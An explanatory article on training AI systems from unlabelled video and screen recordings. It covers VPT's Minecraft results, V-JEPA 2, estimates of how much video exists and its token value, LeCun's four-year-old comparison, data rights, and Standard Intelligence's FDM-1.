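# Training AI on video and observation: what systems learn from it and what it means for capability growth

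## What it means to train on observation

Training on observation means building an AI system from recordings of events, mostly video, with no record of the actions, goals or reasons behind them. Most AI training has used other material. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text, and image recognisers long learned from pictures that people had chosen and labelled. Video is plentiful by comparison, but people who film an activity rarely write down what was being done.

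Projects described as learning from video differ a good deal in their data and training tasks. At OpenAI, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained a program to play the video game Minecraft from about 70,000 hours of other people's play. At Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then used it to steer a robot arm. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models from scratch on text and video together, while Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, continued training a finished language model on YouTube clips without captions.

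### A clip of someone opening a jar

In a four-second clip, a hand closes over the lid of a jar, the lid turns and lifts off, and the contents come into view. The clip shows motion, contact and an outcome.

Video contains more information than it may seem to. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues argued in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (2017) that changing views of an object reveal its three-dimensional shape and whether it is rigid, jointed or soft, all of which a still photograph encodes only indirectly. They also noted that "opening" looks very different for a door, a zipper, a bag and a mouth. In each case, parts move aside and expose what was behind them, and a model with enough examples has some chance of learning this shared pattern.

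Video does not record the forces a person applies, so a grip that is just firm enough and a grip twice as hard look much the same on film. Roberts, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Touch and manual action in chemotherapy-induced peripheral neuropathy*, studied people whose hands had gone numb or tingly after cancer treatment, and worked out what opening a jar requires. Each digit presses towards the centre of the lid to create friction and pushes along the rim to turn it. Pressure and vibration at the skin then guide adjustments to the muscle commands. Of 23 participants with affected hands, 13 reported difficulty opening a jar or bottle. The question asked about difficulty due to weak hands, and the study could not separate lost strength from lost touch, so this result illustrates the role of touch more than it measures it. McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalist Robot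 Learning from Internet Video*, a survey of the field, list force, touch and proprioception (the sense of where one's own limbs are) among the things that robots need for dexterous work and that internet video lacks.

Video also doesn't record intention. If the lid of a jar turns a little and stops, the person may have tried and failed to open it, or may have been checking that it was shut. Goyal and colleagues deliberately built this ambiguity into their dataset by asking people to film pretended actions alongside real ones, so that a model could not identify an action from hand movements alone.

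The clip also shows only one course of events. Turning the lid the other way would have tightened it, but no frame shows that. McCarthy and colleagues add that unlabelled video gives no way to tell which changes a person caused and which came from the surroundings. If the kitchen light flickers as the lid comes off, nothing in the clip rules out that removing the lid caused the flicker. A thousand more clips would make the flicker look like a coincidence, but nearly all of them would show people trying to open a jar, so the effect of turning the lid the wrong way would stay rare in the data.

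AI systems can still learn a fair amount from watching. An article in Mint on world models reports that a video generator, given a photograph of hands holding a jar, can generate video of the hands opening it. The video doesn't specify how hard to squeeze.

### Unlabelled, unselected and action-free

Writers on this subject use "unlabelled" and "raw" for three properties. Data may lack labels (captions or categories). It may be unselected, meaning that no person or filter picked it for a purpose. Or it may lack a record of the key presses or motor commands that produced what the video shows. A dataset can have one of these properties without the others.

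| Footage | Labels | Selection | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something clips, Goyal and colleagues | A phrase for each clip | Staged to order | None |
| Minecraft videos, Baker and colleagues | None | Keyword search, then a filter | None |
| Robot-arm clips, Assran and colleagues | None used | Laboratory recordings; short clips dropped | Yes |
| YouTube clips, Hwang and colleagues | None | By availability and length only | None |
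| Machine-captioned frames, Hwang and colleagues | Captions written by a model | By availability and length only | None |

Something-Something is a highly curated video dataset. To make it, 1,133 crowd workers filmed themselves acting out 174 prewritten phrases, such as "Opening [something]", which yielded 108,499 clips. A clip of someone opening a jar comes with a label, but it still includes no motor commands.

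When Baker and colleagues call their Minecraft videos unlabelled, they mean that the videos have no action labels. They found about 270,000 hours of video through a web search and kept roughly 70,000 after filtering out segments with a player's face in the corner, a channel logo or the wrong game mode. They trained the filter on 8,800 images that paid contractors had marked as clean or unclean, so choosing the unlabelled data still depended on human labels.

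Assran and colleagues use the same word in nearly the opposite sense. They describe 62 hours of robot footage as "unlabeled" because they ignored any information about the task, the reward or whether the attempt succeeded. Yet every frame comes with the position, orientation and opening of the robot's gripper, and the change from one frame to the next gives the action. The jar clip has no such record of actions. Unlabelled video in the strict sense has no human captions or categories and no record of actions.

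Selecting which videos to train on makes a measurable difference. Assran and colleagues trained one model on YT-Temporal-1B, a collection of some 20 million YouTube videos, and another on a curated part of it. The second model scored 1.4 points higher on average across six classification tests. A closer match to the tests could explain part of that gain, because the filter selected for scenes that resembled the training sets of four benchmarks, and three of those benchmarks were among the six tests.

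Hwang and colleagues used the same YouTube collection with hardly any selection, and their data comes closest to the plain meaning of "raw". The video had no captions, but captions still influenced the result through SigLIP, the encoder (a network that turns an image into lists of numbers) that processed the clips for the language model. SigLIP had already learned from many captions, and Tong and colleagues class it among the encoders trained with the help of language.

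### What the model has to predict

In self-supervised learning, the training targets come from the data itself. For example, developers can hide the last second of the jar clip, have the model predict it, and compare the prediction with the real footage. Language models train the same way on text, by predicting the next word.

Training scores each prediction with a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and adjusts the model to reduce it. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next word. When the word after "she unscrewed the" is "lid", the loss is 0.69 if the model gave "lid" a probability of one half, and 0.11 if it gave nine tenths.

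For video there are three main choices of target. Write oₜ for the frame at time t, and read the vertical bar as "given". A model that predicts pixels learns to

minimise −log p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ)

so it should assign high probability to the frame that actually came next. The trouble is how much a frame contains. The glint on the glass and the small print on the jar's label count towards the loss, and neither has much to do with opening it. Goyal and colleagues suspected in 2017 that this was one reason why learning through video prediction had not yet caught on.

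A model can instead predict learned features, a summary of the video in numbers. In simplified form, V-JEPA 2 learns to

minimise ‖P(E(x), m) − E(y)‖₁

Here y is the full clip, x is the clip with patches hidden, and m marks where the hidden patches were. E is the encoder, P is a second network that predicts the missing summaries, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. Assran and colleagues chose this target so that the model could follow an object's path without having to predict the position of every blade of grass. An encoder that gave every clip the same summary would have zero error. They prevent this partly by taking the targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Hwang and colleagues also predict features, but for the next patch in sequence.

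The remaining target is the action. Write aₜ for the action at time t and π for the policy, the rule that picks actions. The model learns to

minimise −Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

which amounts to imitation: do what the person did in that situation. But aₜ is nowhere in the video. Baker and colleagues recorded contractors playing Minecraft with every key press and mouse movement logged, and used just under 2,000 hours of this to train an inverse dynamics model, which looks at the frames before and after a moment and infers the action between them. Its guesses then served as targets for the unlabelled videos. Because the method starts from labelled recordings, they call it semi-supervised.

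Inferring an action after it happens is easier than predicting it. Once a jar lid has moved a quarter-turn, there is little doubt about what the hand did, whereas predicting the action from the earlier frames alone requires guessing what the person wants. An inverse dynamics model might well recover the twist of the wrist, but the grip force would be harder to recover because it leaves much less visible evidence.

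None of these targets quite yields a world model, which engineers normally define as a model that predicts how a scene will change, usually given an action. In notation, it is p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), where s is the state of the scene and a is the action. For example, it should predict a looser lid if the action is "turn anticlockwise" and a tighter one if it is "turn clockwise". A plain video predictor forecasts whatever usually comes next. Assran and colleagues say the same of V-JEPA 2 after its training on a million hours of video, and they added the robot footage, with its actions, to teach it the effects of actions. Some papers use the term differently. A survey called *World Models* (2026) includes systems that answer questions in words about what an action would do, without generating images, and *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) proposes the term for a single system that perceives,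 keeps track of the world over long stretches and acts in it.

### Measuring size and growth

A token is the unit into which text or video is cut before a model processes it. In text, it is a word or part of one. V-JEPA 2 cuts video into blocks two frames deep and 16 pixels square, so a four-second clip of someone opening a jar, at four frames a second and 256 by 256 pixels, becomes 2,048 tokens. Hwang and colleagues sample one frame every five seconds and get 64.4 billion tokens from 6.99 million clips, or roughly 115 tokens per second of video, against about 510 for V-JEPA 2. The same clip could produce about four times as many tokens in one dataset as in another, so comparing trillions of text tokens with trillions of video tokens means little unless we know how the video was cut.

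A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as model size, data or compute (the amount of calculation spent on training) grows. Tong and colleagues fit

L(C) = A·C^(−α) + E

where L is the loss, C is compute, A and α come from the fit, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. For pixel prediction E would include things like the exact slosh of the brine. If α were 0.1, ten times the compute would remove about a fifth of the loss above E, and the next tenfold increase would remove a fifth of what remained.

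Compute-optimal allocation is the split of a fixed compute budget between model size and training tokens that gives the lowest loss. For text, Tong and colleagues find that the best model size grows as C^0.47 and the best number of tokens as C^0.53, where C is compute. With a hundred times the compute, the best model is therefore about 9 times larger and trained on about 11 times as many tokens. For images, they find that the best split puts more of the budget into data.

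Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and another on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of unlabelled video. The second model answered the questions better, even though it trained on only a fifth as many question tokens.

### Two claims to test

Interest in video rests on two claims that people often conflate. The first is that video teaches things that text does not. Tong and colleagues call text "a lossy compression of reality", and the sentence "she opened the jar" does leave out most of what a video of it would show. But a language model may still learn those details from other text. Text also covers some things a camera misses, such as how hard to grip the lid and what to do when it sticks.

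Researchers have long disagreed about whether a model can learn enough about the world from text alone. Goyal and colleagues cited the puzzle of working out what "it" refers to when a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. They thought that language understanding might need visual experience to get much further with such cases. Mint describes the opposite view, taken by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, that training a language model already amounts to learning a world model. The article's best evidence is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark", remains unconvinced.

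Experiments that add video and hold the rest of the training fixed can be better evidence than either side's intuitions. On WinoGrande, a large set of puzzles like the one about the trophy, Hwang and colleagues' model scored 61.6% with video training and 61.9% without. This is only one small model on one test, but the result doesn't support the idea that video supplies the missing common sense. The same video training raised the model's average score on questions about images by 5.1 points.

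The other claim is that video removes a limit on growth. Hwang and colleagues cite a projection that models will have used all public human text within a decade, and an estimate that video holds about 2.6 times as much as the indexed web in text-token equivalents. The claim depends not only on a large supply but also on the abilities people care about continuing to improve as models train on more video. In the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, performance on images and video improved within the first 30% of training, or about 19 billion tokens, and then levelled off. The model had only 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so a larger one might have kept improving for longer.

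## How much video exists and what an hour of it can teach

How much video can add to the supply of training data depends on how much video exists and how much text a second of it is equivalent to. Outsiders can estimate the amount of video reasonably well, but the text equivalent is close to guesswork, and most of the disagreement about video's potential comes from it.

### The 2024 estimates

The figures people quote most often come from *Will we run out of data?* (2022) by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, who work with Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. The numbers below are from their 2024 revision.

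The estimate starts with text. Google does not publish the size of its index, so the estimate uses 100 words, from common to rare, and compares how often each occurs in a known collection of web pages with the number of results Google reports. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the known collection, and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The actual median was also 250 billion, with a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. A page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. A simulation that accounted for the uncertainties gave 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

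Much of that text is low quality. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that, after removing duplicates, developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without losing much performance. Developers can also train on the good part several times. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, another 2024 estimate, assumes that developers use a fifth of the text five times, so the two adjustments cancel out and leave about 500 trillion tokens. The largest training sets publicly known at the time had about 15 trillion.

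Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the video on the web amounts to 1,350 trillion text tokens. They took YouTube's figure of 500 hours uploaded every minute, about a trillion seconds a year, and assumed ten years at that rate. They counted each second of video as one image and each image as 30 text tokens. The 30 is a compromise between an older estimate that an image holds at least as much information as three text tokens and the hundreds of tokens that image encoders produce. YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic, so they divided by 0.07 to cover the rest of the web.

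The paper's token count for YouTube contains a multiplication error. Ten trillion seconds at 30 tokens each is 300 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. Its published video total of 1,350 trillion tokens matches a rate of 10 tokens a second. At 30, the total would be about 4,000 trillion. The error changes the ratio of video to text. Dividing 1,350 trillion by the 510 trillion tokens of text gives 2.6, the ratio Hwang and colleagues cite, while the stated inputs give about 8. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that adding video would not change their forecast much, which is harder to defend if the ratio is 8. The corrected figures are still rough, because the rate of 30 tokens a second was a guess.

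In its other 2024 estimate, Epoch AI multiplied about 14 billion YouTube videos by a mean length of 615 seconds and rounded the result up to 10 trillion seconds. It reasoned that the whole internet could not hold much more video, since YouTube already had 7% of all traffic. Epoch AI used the same statistic to justify a fourteenfold increase in one estimate and almost no increase in the other. Traffic is a poor guide to how much video exists because it measures what people watch. According to IBC, a trade outlet for broadcasters, the research firm Omdia found that 1% of YouTube's videos attract 91% of the viewing time.

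Epoch AI's central estimate was that each image or second of video is equivalent to 22 text tokens, with a range from 2 to 290. At that rate, ten trillion seconds of video and ten trillion images add about 400 trillion tokens, roughly equal to the amount of text. Only half of those tokens come from video. The other half come from images, including many photographs that never leave a phone.

### Newer figures

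The most recent revision is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025. It keeps the stock of public text between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, but suggests that images, video and audio might increase the total tenfold or more, compared with a rough doubling a year earlier. The new figure assumes the token counts of existing encoders and does not reflect a tenfold increase in known video. Epoch AI warns that it is unclear how to compare these tokens with text, and adds that the estimate holds only if training on the extra data improves abilities people value about as much as training on text does.

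Counts of YouTube videos have a firmer basis. *How big is YouTube?* (Zuckerman, 2023) describes a method similar to dialling random phone numbers. If one call in a hundred connects, about one number in a hundred is in use. Zuckerman's group generated random video addresses, tested about 32,000 at a time, and found a video roughly once in every 50,000 attempts. From this, they estimated that YouTube had 13.3 billion videos, over 4 billion of them posted in 2023.

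By early 2026 the number of YouTube videos was heading for 30 billion, according to Omdia figures in Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). Omdia puts their total running time at 280,000 years, or about 2.5 billion hours. The earlier estimate of 13.3 billion videos, at 615 seconds each, gives about 2.3 billion hours, so the number of videos more than doubled while the running time barely rose. If both estimates are right, the average video shrank from about ten minutes to five. YouTube's short-clip format, Shorts, is a likely reason, though a difference in methods could also explain it. Either way, the number of uploads overstates the growth in hours.

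People could film far more than they do. Villalobos and colleagues note that manufacturers made 7 billion camera sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded for a year, they would produce over a thousand times as much video as the web holds. By comparison, ten million people typing for eight hours a day would write about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Video is much cheaper to produce than text, but most footage from a camera that runs all day shows little happening.

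### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and is a senior author on the paper by Tong and colleagues, argues for video by comparing a large language model with a four-year-old child. The comparison doesn't require an estimate of how much video is on YouTube.

Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes one version of LeCun's comparison between a language model's training text and what a child sees. A large language model trains on roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about one megabyte a second, so LeCun estimates that the child has also taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes. Sixteen thousand hours is 58 million seconds, so one nerve would carry 0.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes and two would carry 1.2 × 10¹⁴. The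 waking time averages a reasonable 11 hours a day.

LeCun's numbers vary between tellings. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in 10¹⁵ bytes, and the text comes to only 2 × 10¹³ bytes. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, a set of notes on LeCun's points, calculates the 20 megabytes from two eyes with a million nerve fibres each, and 10 bytes a second per fibre. On these numbers the child takes in 50 times as much data as the text contains, while in the other version the two amounts are about equal. The argument is the same in both versions, so it probably doesn't depend much on the ratio. In either version, a child takes in a vast amount of sensory data in a few years, and a person could never read as much text as a language model does.

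The figure of 10¹⁴ bytes for text is reasonable if it refers to a training set. At four bytes per token, it is 25 trillion tokens, not far above the largest known training sets of 2024. But The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* attributes a stronger claim to LeCun, that all the text on the internet is about 10¹⁴ bytes. By the median estimates of Villalobos and colleagues, Google's index alone has 250 billion pages of 7,000 bytes each, or about 17 times that amount.

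The larger problem is on the visual side, where the result depends on how many text tokens a second of sight is worth. LeCun's comparison assumes two megabytes a second and four bytes per text token, which makes each second worth 500,000 tokens. At that rate, the four-year-old's 58 million waking seconds contain about as much data as a language model is trained on. At Epoch AI's central rate of 22 tokens a second, they are worth 1.3 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of a large training set. Even at 290 tokens a second, they are worth only 17 billion.

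LeCun counts the raw signal, while Epoch AI starts from what a compact encoder keeps. Neither rate comes from measuring what anyone learned. The gap between them is mostly redundancy in the raw signal. When a jar stands on a table, each frame is nearly identical to the one before, and a small child spends many of those 16,000 hours looking at the same rooms and few faces.

Le reports LeCun's reply that video is more redundant than text, but that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. LeCun is right, because a model can predict a hidden patch of an image only if the visible patches are related to it. Television static has no redundancy, so a model can learn nothing from it except that it is static.

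But the static is also a good reason not to count bytes. An hour of it would take up more space than an hour of kitchen footage, because static doesn't compress. The Next Web reports that LeCun himself prefers feature prediction, which also drops such detail. If most of the signal is noise to be dropped, that noise shouldn't count towards the child's total.

### The child also acts and listens

A child with a jar can turn the lid the wrong way, feel it tighten, and try again. Much of what she sees results from her own movements, and she knows which movements she made. Unlabelled video has no record of the movements behind it, so 16,000 hours of a child's vision are better training material than 16,000 hours of someone else's film, even if both contain the same number of bytes. Villalobos and colleagues think AI systems will probably have to learn from interacting with the world, including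 by running their own experiments, to go beyond what people already know about it.

Other people also talk to the child. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) puts the number of words a child hears by the age of five at 25 to 50 million. At 11 waking hours a day, that is 20 to 40 words a minute. Some of these words are about whatever is in front of her ("hold it tight", "other way"), so her experience is closer to a video with patchy commentary than to silent footage. But a lot of the talk is about other things, such as dinner or the neighbours, and she has to work out which words apply to what she is seeing.

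The word count also supports LeCun. Ten trillion tokens is about 8 trillion words, some 200,000 times what the child hears. *AI Learning Efficiency* sets a deliberately high ceiling by assuming that someone speaks to the child at 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day, and still reaches only 105 million words in four years. Something must make up for the missing text. Vision is one candidate, but so are touch, action, being corrected, and whatever structure the brain has at birth. Children born blind learn to speak and to reason about objects without any of the visual data in LeCun's calculation. His comparison therefore shows that people don't need trillions of words, but not that they make up the difference by watching.

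### Counting an hour in tokens

Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* is a good place to see how much a token count depends on the encoder. The company trained FDM-1, a model that operates a computer, on part of a collection of 11 million hours of screen recordings. It says that its encoder fits almost two hours of video, at 30 frames a second, into a million tokens. At exactly two hours, the collection is

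11,000,000 hours ÷ 2 hours × 1,000,000 tokens = 5.5 trillion tokens

According to the company's own table, a million tokens cover 1 hour 40 minutes of video, which raises the total to 6.6 trillion tokens. Ordinary vision-language models (systems that answer questions about images) use a million tokens on one minute of such video, according to the company. At that rate, the same recordings would come to 660 trillion tokens, more than the median estimate for all the text in Google's index.

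A developer can also skip frames. Tong and colleagues sampled one frame a second and shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels. When they trained on raw pixels, they cut each frame into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 tokens. An hour of video is then 3,600 × 256, or about 920,000 tokens.

The table applies these rates, and those from the previous section, to an hour of video and to Omdia's 280,000 years of YouTube.

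| Rate | Tokens per hour | All of YouTube, in trillions |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's central text equivalent, 22 a second | 79,000 | 190 |
| Hwang and colleagues, one frame every five seconds | 410,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard Intelligence's encoder, 30 frames a second | 600,000 | 1,500 |
| Tong and colleagues, one frame a second | 920,000 | 2,300 |
| V-JEPA 2, four frames a second | 1.8 million | 4,500 |
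| Vision-language models, as Standard Intelligence describes them | 60 million | 150,000 |

Epoch AI's 22, in the first row, estimates the value of a second of video in text. The other rows count the tokens a model has to process, which determines how much computation an hour of video takes. An encoder that needs a hundred times as many tokens gives the model about a hundred times as much to read, but there is no reason to expect the model to learn a hundred times as much. The tenfold figure from 2025 has this problem because it uses the output of existing encoders to measure supply. A more efficient encoder would make the supply look smaller, even though the same computing budget could then cover more hours.

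Using fewer tokens risks losing important information. One frame a second is enough to show that a jar is now open, but it may miss the twist that opened it. Standard Intelligence points out that screen recordings are especially uneven, since a cursor crossing a blank screen contains almost no information and a scrolling page of text contains a great deal. An encoder that uses the same number of tokens for every frame will use too many on the cursor or too few to keep the text clear. The company tested its own encoder partly by having a model transcribe text from the screen.

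A more pessimistic estimate of an hour's value counts only the speech, which Villalobos and colleagues mention might contain the overwhelming majority of the useful information in videos. People speak 100 to 160 words a minute, or 7,500 to 12,000 tokens an hour. If someone talked through every minute on YouTube, a full transcript would contain 18 to 29 trillion tokens, about one or two times the largest known text training set of 2024. That is only about 5% of the text in Google's index, so video can be a large new supply of training data only if models also learn from the pictures.

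### Who can use it

For text, developers can start from Common Crawl, an open collection of over 250 billion web pages. The largest known store of video, YouTube, belongs to Google, which also builds the Gemini models. Cyprus Mail reports that Daoud Jackson, an Omdia analyst who does not speak for Google, says YouTube's content forms the backbone of Gemini's video training data.

Google hosts these videos but mostly doesn't own them. YouTube says in its guidance for journalists that channel owners control the rights to what they post, and that anyone who wants to show a video should contact the owner. A reporter can do this for one clip, but a developer can't do it for a training set when, by YouTube's own count, people upload over 20 million videos a day.

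Researchers outside Google, including Tong and colleagues at Meta, have nonetheless trained on YouTube videos. They were able to get the files, whether or not the owners or the law permitted it.

In 2024, Epoch AI described the law on training data as unsettled. The main dispute was whether using published work to train a general-purpose model counts as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Epoch AI expected copyright to have little effect on the total volume of data, even if copyright owners won. Individual authors would struggle to prove that a model had trained on their work, and few could afford a lawsuit. Large publishers could sue, but they could also sell licences, as The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media had done with OpenAI. Epoch AI thought any data lost would come mostly from high-quality sources.

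That analysis was about text and only partly applies to video. Broadcasters and music companies resemble large publishers, and Omdia's figures in IBC put professionally filmed content at 46% of YouTube viewing. The person who filmed herself opening a jar is more like the blogger who will never sue. Her clip may be more useful than a music video for learning how hands move objects, so losing professional material might do less harm than it would with text. But her clip, unlike a blog page on the open web, is on a platform whose owner can restrict bulk downloading without going to court.

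Phones and messaging apps also hold a lot of private video, but training on it is much harder to justify. Villalobos and colleagues considered the text equivalent (private messages and closed social media) and judged that training on it would gravely violate users' privacy and probably meet legal challenges. They also noted that no single developer could gather it all, because competing companies hold it. Both points apply to video at least as strongly, since home footage shows faces, rooms and children.

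So far, developers have disclosed using only a small fraction of existing video. The 11 million hours that Standard Intelligence collected are less than 0.5% of YouTube's total running time, and the million hours used to train V-JEPA 2 are about 0.04%. Standard Intelligence says its limit used to be data and is now computing power.

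## Learning actions from Minecraft videos and screen recordings

Baker and colleagues tested how well a program could learn to play Minecraft by imitating actions that another model had inferred from video. In 2026, Standard Intelligence applied the same method to recordings of people using computers.

### From logged play to a Minecraft player

Baker and colleagues hired players through a freelancing site at $20 an hour and gave them a modified copy of Minecraft that logged their actions. At first the players had no task beyond playing as they normally would. The team used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which takes 128 frames at a time (6.4 seconds of play) and estimates

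p(aₜ | o₁, …, o₁₂₈)

for every frame t. Frames near the end of a window have little later footage to draw on, so the team kept only the labels for the middle 64 frames and then slid the window along. On logged play that the model had not trained on, it got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements.

The team then ran this model over its 70,000 hours of web video, about 5 billion frames, and trained a policy to predict each inferred action from the current and earlier frames alone. The policy had half a billion parameters, and training took nine days on 720 graphics processors. Nobody logged the keys pressed in the web videos, so the labels for them can't be checked directly. Their accuracy is probably somewhat lower than 90.6%, because the contractors all used the same game version and display settings.

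Inferring an action after it happens is easier than predicting it. An inverse dynamics model only has to learn how Minecraft responds to its controls, which is the same for everyone, while the policy has to learn what players tend to want. When Baker and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same logged play, the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data to do equally well.

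They also tested how much logged play the method needs. They trained labelling models on different amounts, had each label the same 3,000 hours of early-game video, and trained a fresh policy on each set of labels. With less than 10 hours of logged play, the policy crafted nothing. Policies began making crafting tables, a basic item that most others depend on, at 50 hours, and improved little or not at all beyond 100 hours. A hundred hours cost about $2,000, compared with about $160,000 for all the project's contractor spending.

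Adding more web video kept improving the policies for longer. Policies began making crafting tables only with more than 5,000 hours of training video. After extra training on recordings of people building houses, only the policy trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. But that policy was also seven times larger than the others in the comparison, and in a separate test larger models did better after this extra training. It may therefore have made stone tools as much because of its size as because of the extra video.

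### Before and after reinforcement learning

To progress in Minecraft, a player hits a tree to get logs, turns the logs into planks and the planks into a crafting table, and then makes pickaxes of wood, stone, iron and diamond, in that order. After training by imitation alone, the policy could chop trees, swim, hunt animals and eat berries. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44.

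After extra training on 420 hours of logged house-building, the policy made 213 times as many crafting tables and its first wooden and stone tools. That works out to about 40 tables an hour, seven times the contractors' rate. Players don't need that many, so the policy seems to have learned how to make a table but not when to stop making them.

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a score, and adjusts to score higher. The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes to make one. The program earned points for each item along the way, from 1 for a wooden pickaxe to 8 for the diamond one.

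A program that started from nothing earned almost no points. Getting a single log takes 60 consecutive frames of hitting the tree, and a program that presses the attack button at random half the time has one chance in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion, of doing that. A program that started from the video-trained policy got as far as mining iron ore and building furnaces. The best one started from the same policy after extra training on early-game videos, and it obtained these items within ten minutes:

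| Item | Share of the program's games | Share of human players' games |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamonds | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

This worked only because the team penalised the program for drifting away from what it had learned from video. The penalty was

ρ · KL(π_video, π)

where π_video is the policy before reinforcement learning, π is the policy in training, and KL measures how far apart their action probabilities are. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank a little each round, to about 0.03 by the end. Without the penalty the program never got past logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Knowing how to use a furnace earns nothing until there is ore to smelt, and by then training would have overwritten it.

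The program played about 1.4 million ten-minute games, or 233,000 hours, more than three times as much play as the videos contained. Video made an otherwise hopeless learning problem solvable, but most of the skill at mining diamonds came from practice. A developer can run Minecraft on thousands of processors at once, and mistakes in the game do no real damage. That kind of practice is harder to arrange on a live banking website or with a physical object such as a jar.

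### Copying average behaviour

Imitation reproduces whatever people typically did in a situation, including pausing. Human players touch neither keys nor mouse in 35% of frames, but early versions of the policy were often idle in more than 95%, probably because after a few idle frames the best prediction is another idle frame. A person who stops to get a glass of water starts playing again when they return, but the policy has nothing similar to prompt it to resume. Baker and colleagues dealt with this by deleting idle frames from the training data.

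Averaging also causes problems within a single frame. Suppose half the players in some situation press "forward" and "attack", and the other half press "left" and "drop item". A policy that decides on each key separately gives each of the four a probability of one half. It will sometimes move forward while dropping its item, which no player did, and one time in sixteen it will press none of the four keys. A version of the policy that worked this way produced many idle frames even after the team removed every idle frame from the training data. The team then switched to a policy that chooses among 8,461 whole combinations of keys.

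Neither fix gives the policy a goal. It plays like a mixture of the people who post beginners' guides, and a user cannot direct it to a particular task. The team also tried training on the speech in the videos, so that a phrase like "I am going to build a house" might direct the policy. This made it weakly steerable.

Models that predicted human actions better also didn't reliably play better. Of three model sizes, the smallest was the worst at predicting actions in web video but the best at crafting. The extra training on house-building reversed the crafting order. The larger models may have learned too much about how web videos look. This result makes it harder to forecast ability from a falling loss curve, as people do with language models.

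### FDM-1

Standard Intelligence announced FDM-1 in February 2026. Contractors recorded 40,000 hours of computer use with their actions logged, about 20 times what Baker and colleagues had used. The company trained an inverse dynamics model on these recordings and used it to label the actions in its collection of 11 million hours of screen video. It then trained FDM-1 to predict the next key press or mouse movement from the frames and actions so far. The company used only part of the collection for this training and doesn't say how much, although MPost's *Standard Intelligence Launches FDM-1* (2026) reports that the model trained on more than 11 million hours.

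Computer work needs a longer memory than Minecraft. A number typed into a spreadsheet may have been on the screen 20 minutes earlier, but the Minecraft policy processed only about six seconds of footage at a time. FDM-1's compact video encoder lets it process up to an hour and 40 minutes of video at once. The company trained the encoder by hiding parts of the video and having it predict them. On a test of transcribing text from the screen, the encoder learned about 100 times faster than a standard image encoder.

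Labels are also harder to infer. Copying text changes nothing on the screen, and it becomes clear that the person copied it only when the same text appears somewhere else. The labelling model therefore processes a whole stretch of video at once. It starts with all the actions blank, fills in the ones it predicts with the most confidence, and uses those to work out the rest. A more conventional training method led to frequent typos in the labels.

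FDM-1 outputs individual key presses, key releases and mouse movements. It sorts mouse movements into 49 sizes in each direction, with finer steps for small movements. It did not start out as a language model and doesn't reason in words before acting, though its training data included about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts.

### What the company measured and what it demonstrated

Standard Intelligence compared models trained on the contractors' logged actions with models trained on inferred ones, running 5,000 attempts per task at each stage of training. Models trained on inferred actions did better at hitting targets with the mouse, remembering symbols and operating parts of an interface. They improved more slowly on typing and verbal tasks, which the company attributes to noise in the labels. The company describes the inferred labels as near parity with logged actions, which seems fair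 for mouse use but overstated for typing. The mouse result may also reflect the quantity of data, because the contractor data began to repeat early in training and the company cut that comparison short.

The company trained FDM-1 further on less than an hour of recordings of someone steering a car with arrow keys. At the start of this training, FDM-1 picked the correct option out of "left", "right" and "nothing" 50% of the time, well ahead of a model that had the same video encoder but no training on internet video. Random guessing would get 33%, but always answering "nothing" might beat 50% unless the company balanced the test, because a driver on a straight road mostly presses nothing. The comparison with the other model is better evidence that FDM-1 learned something from screen recordings that helps with driving.

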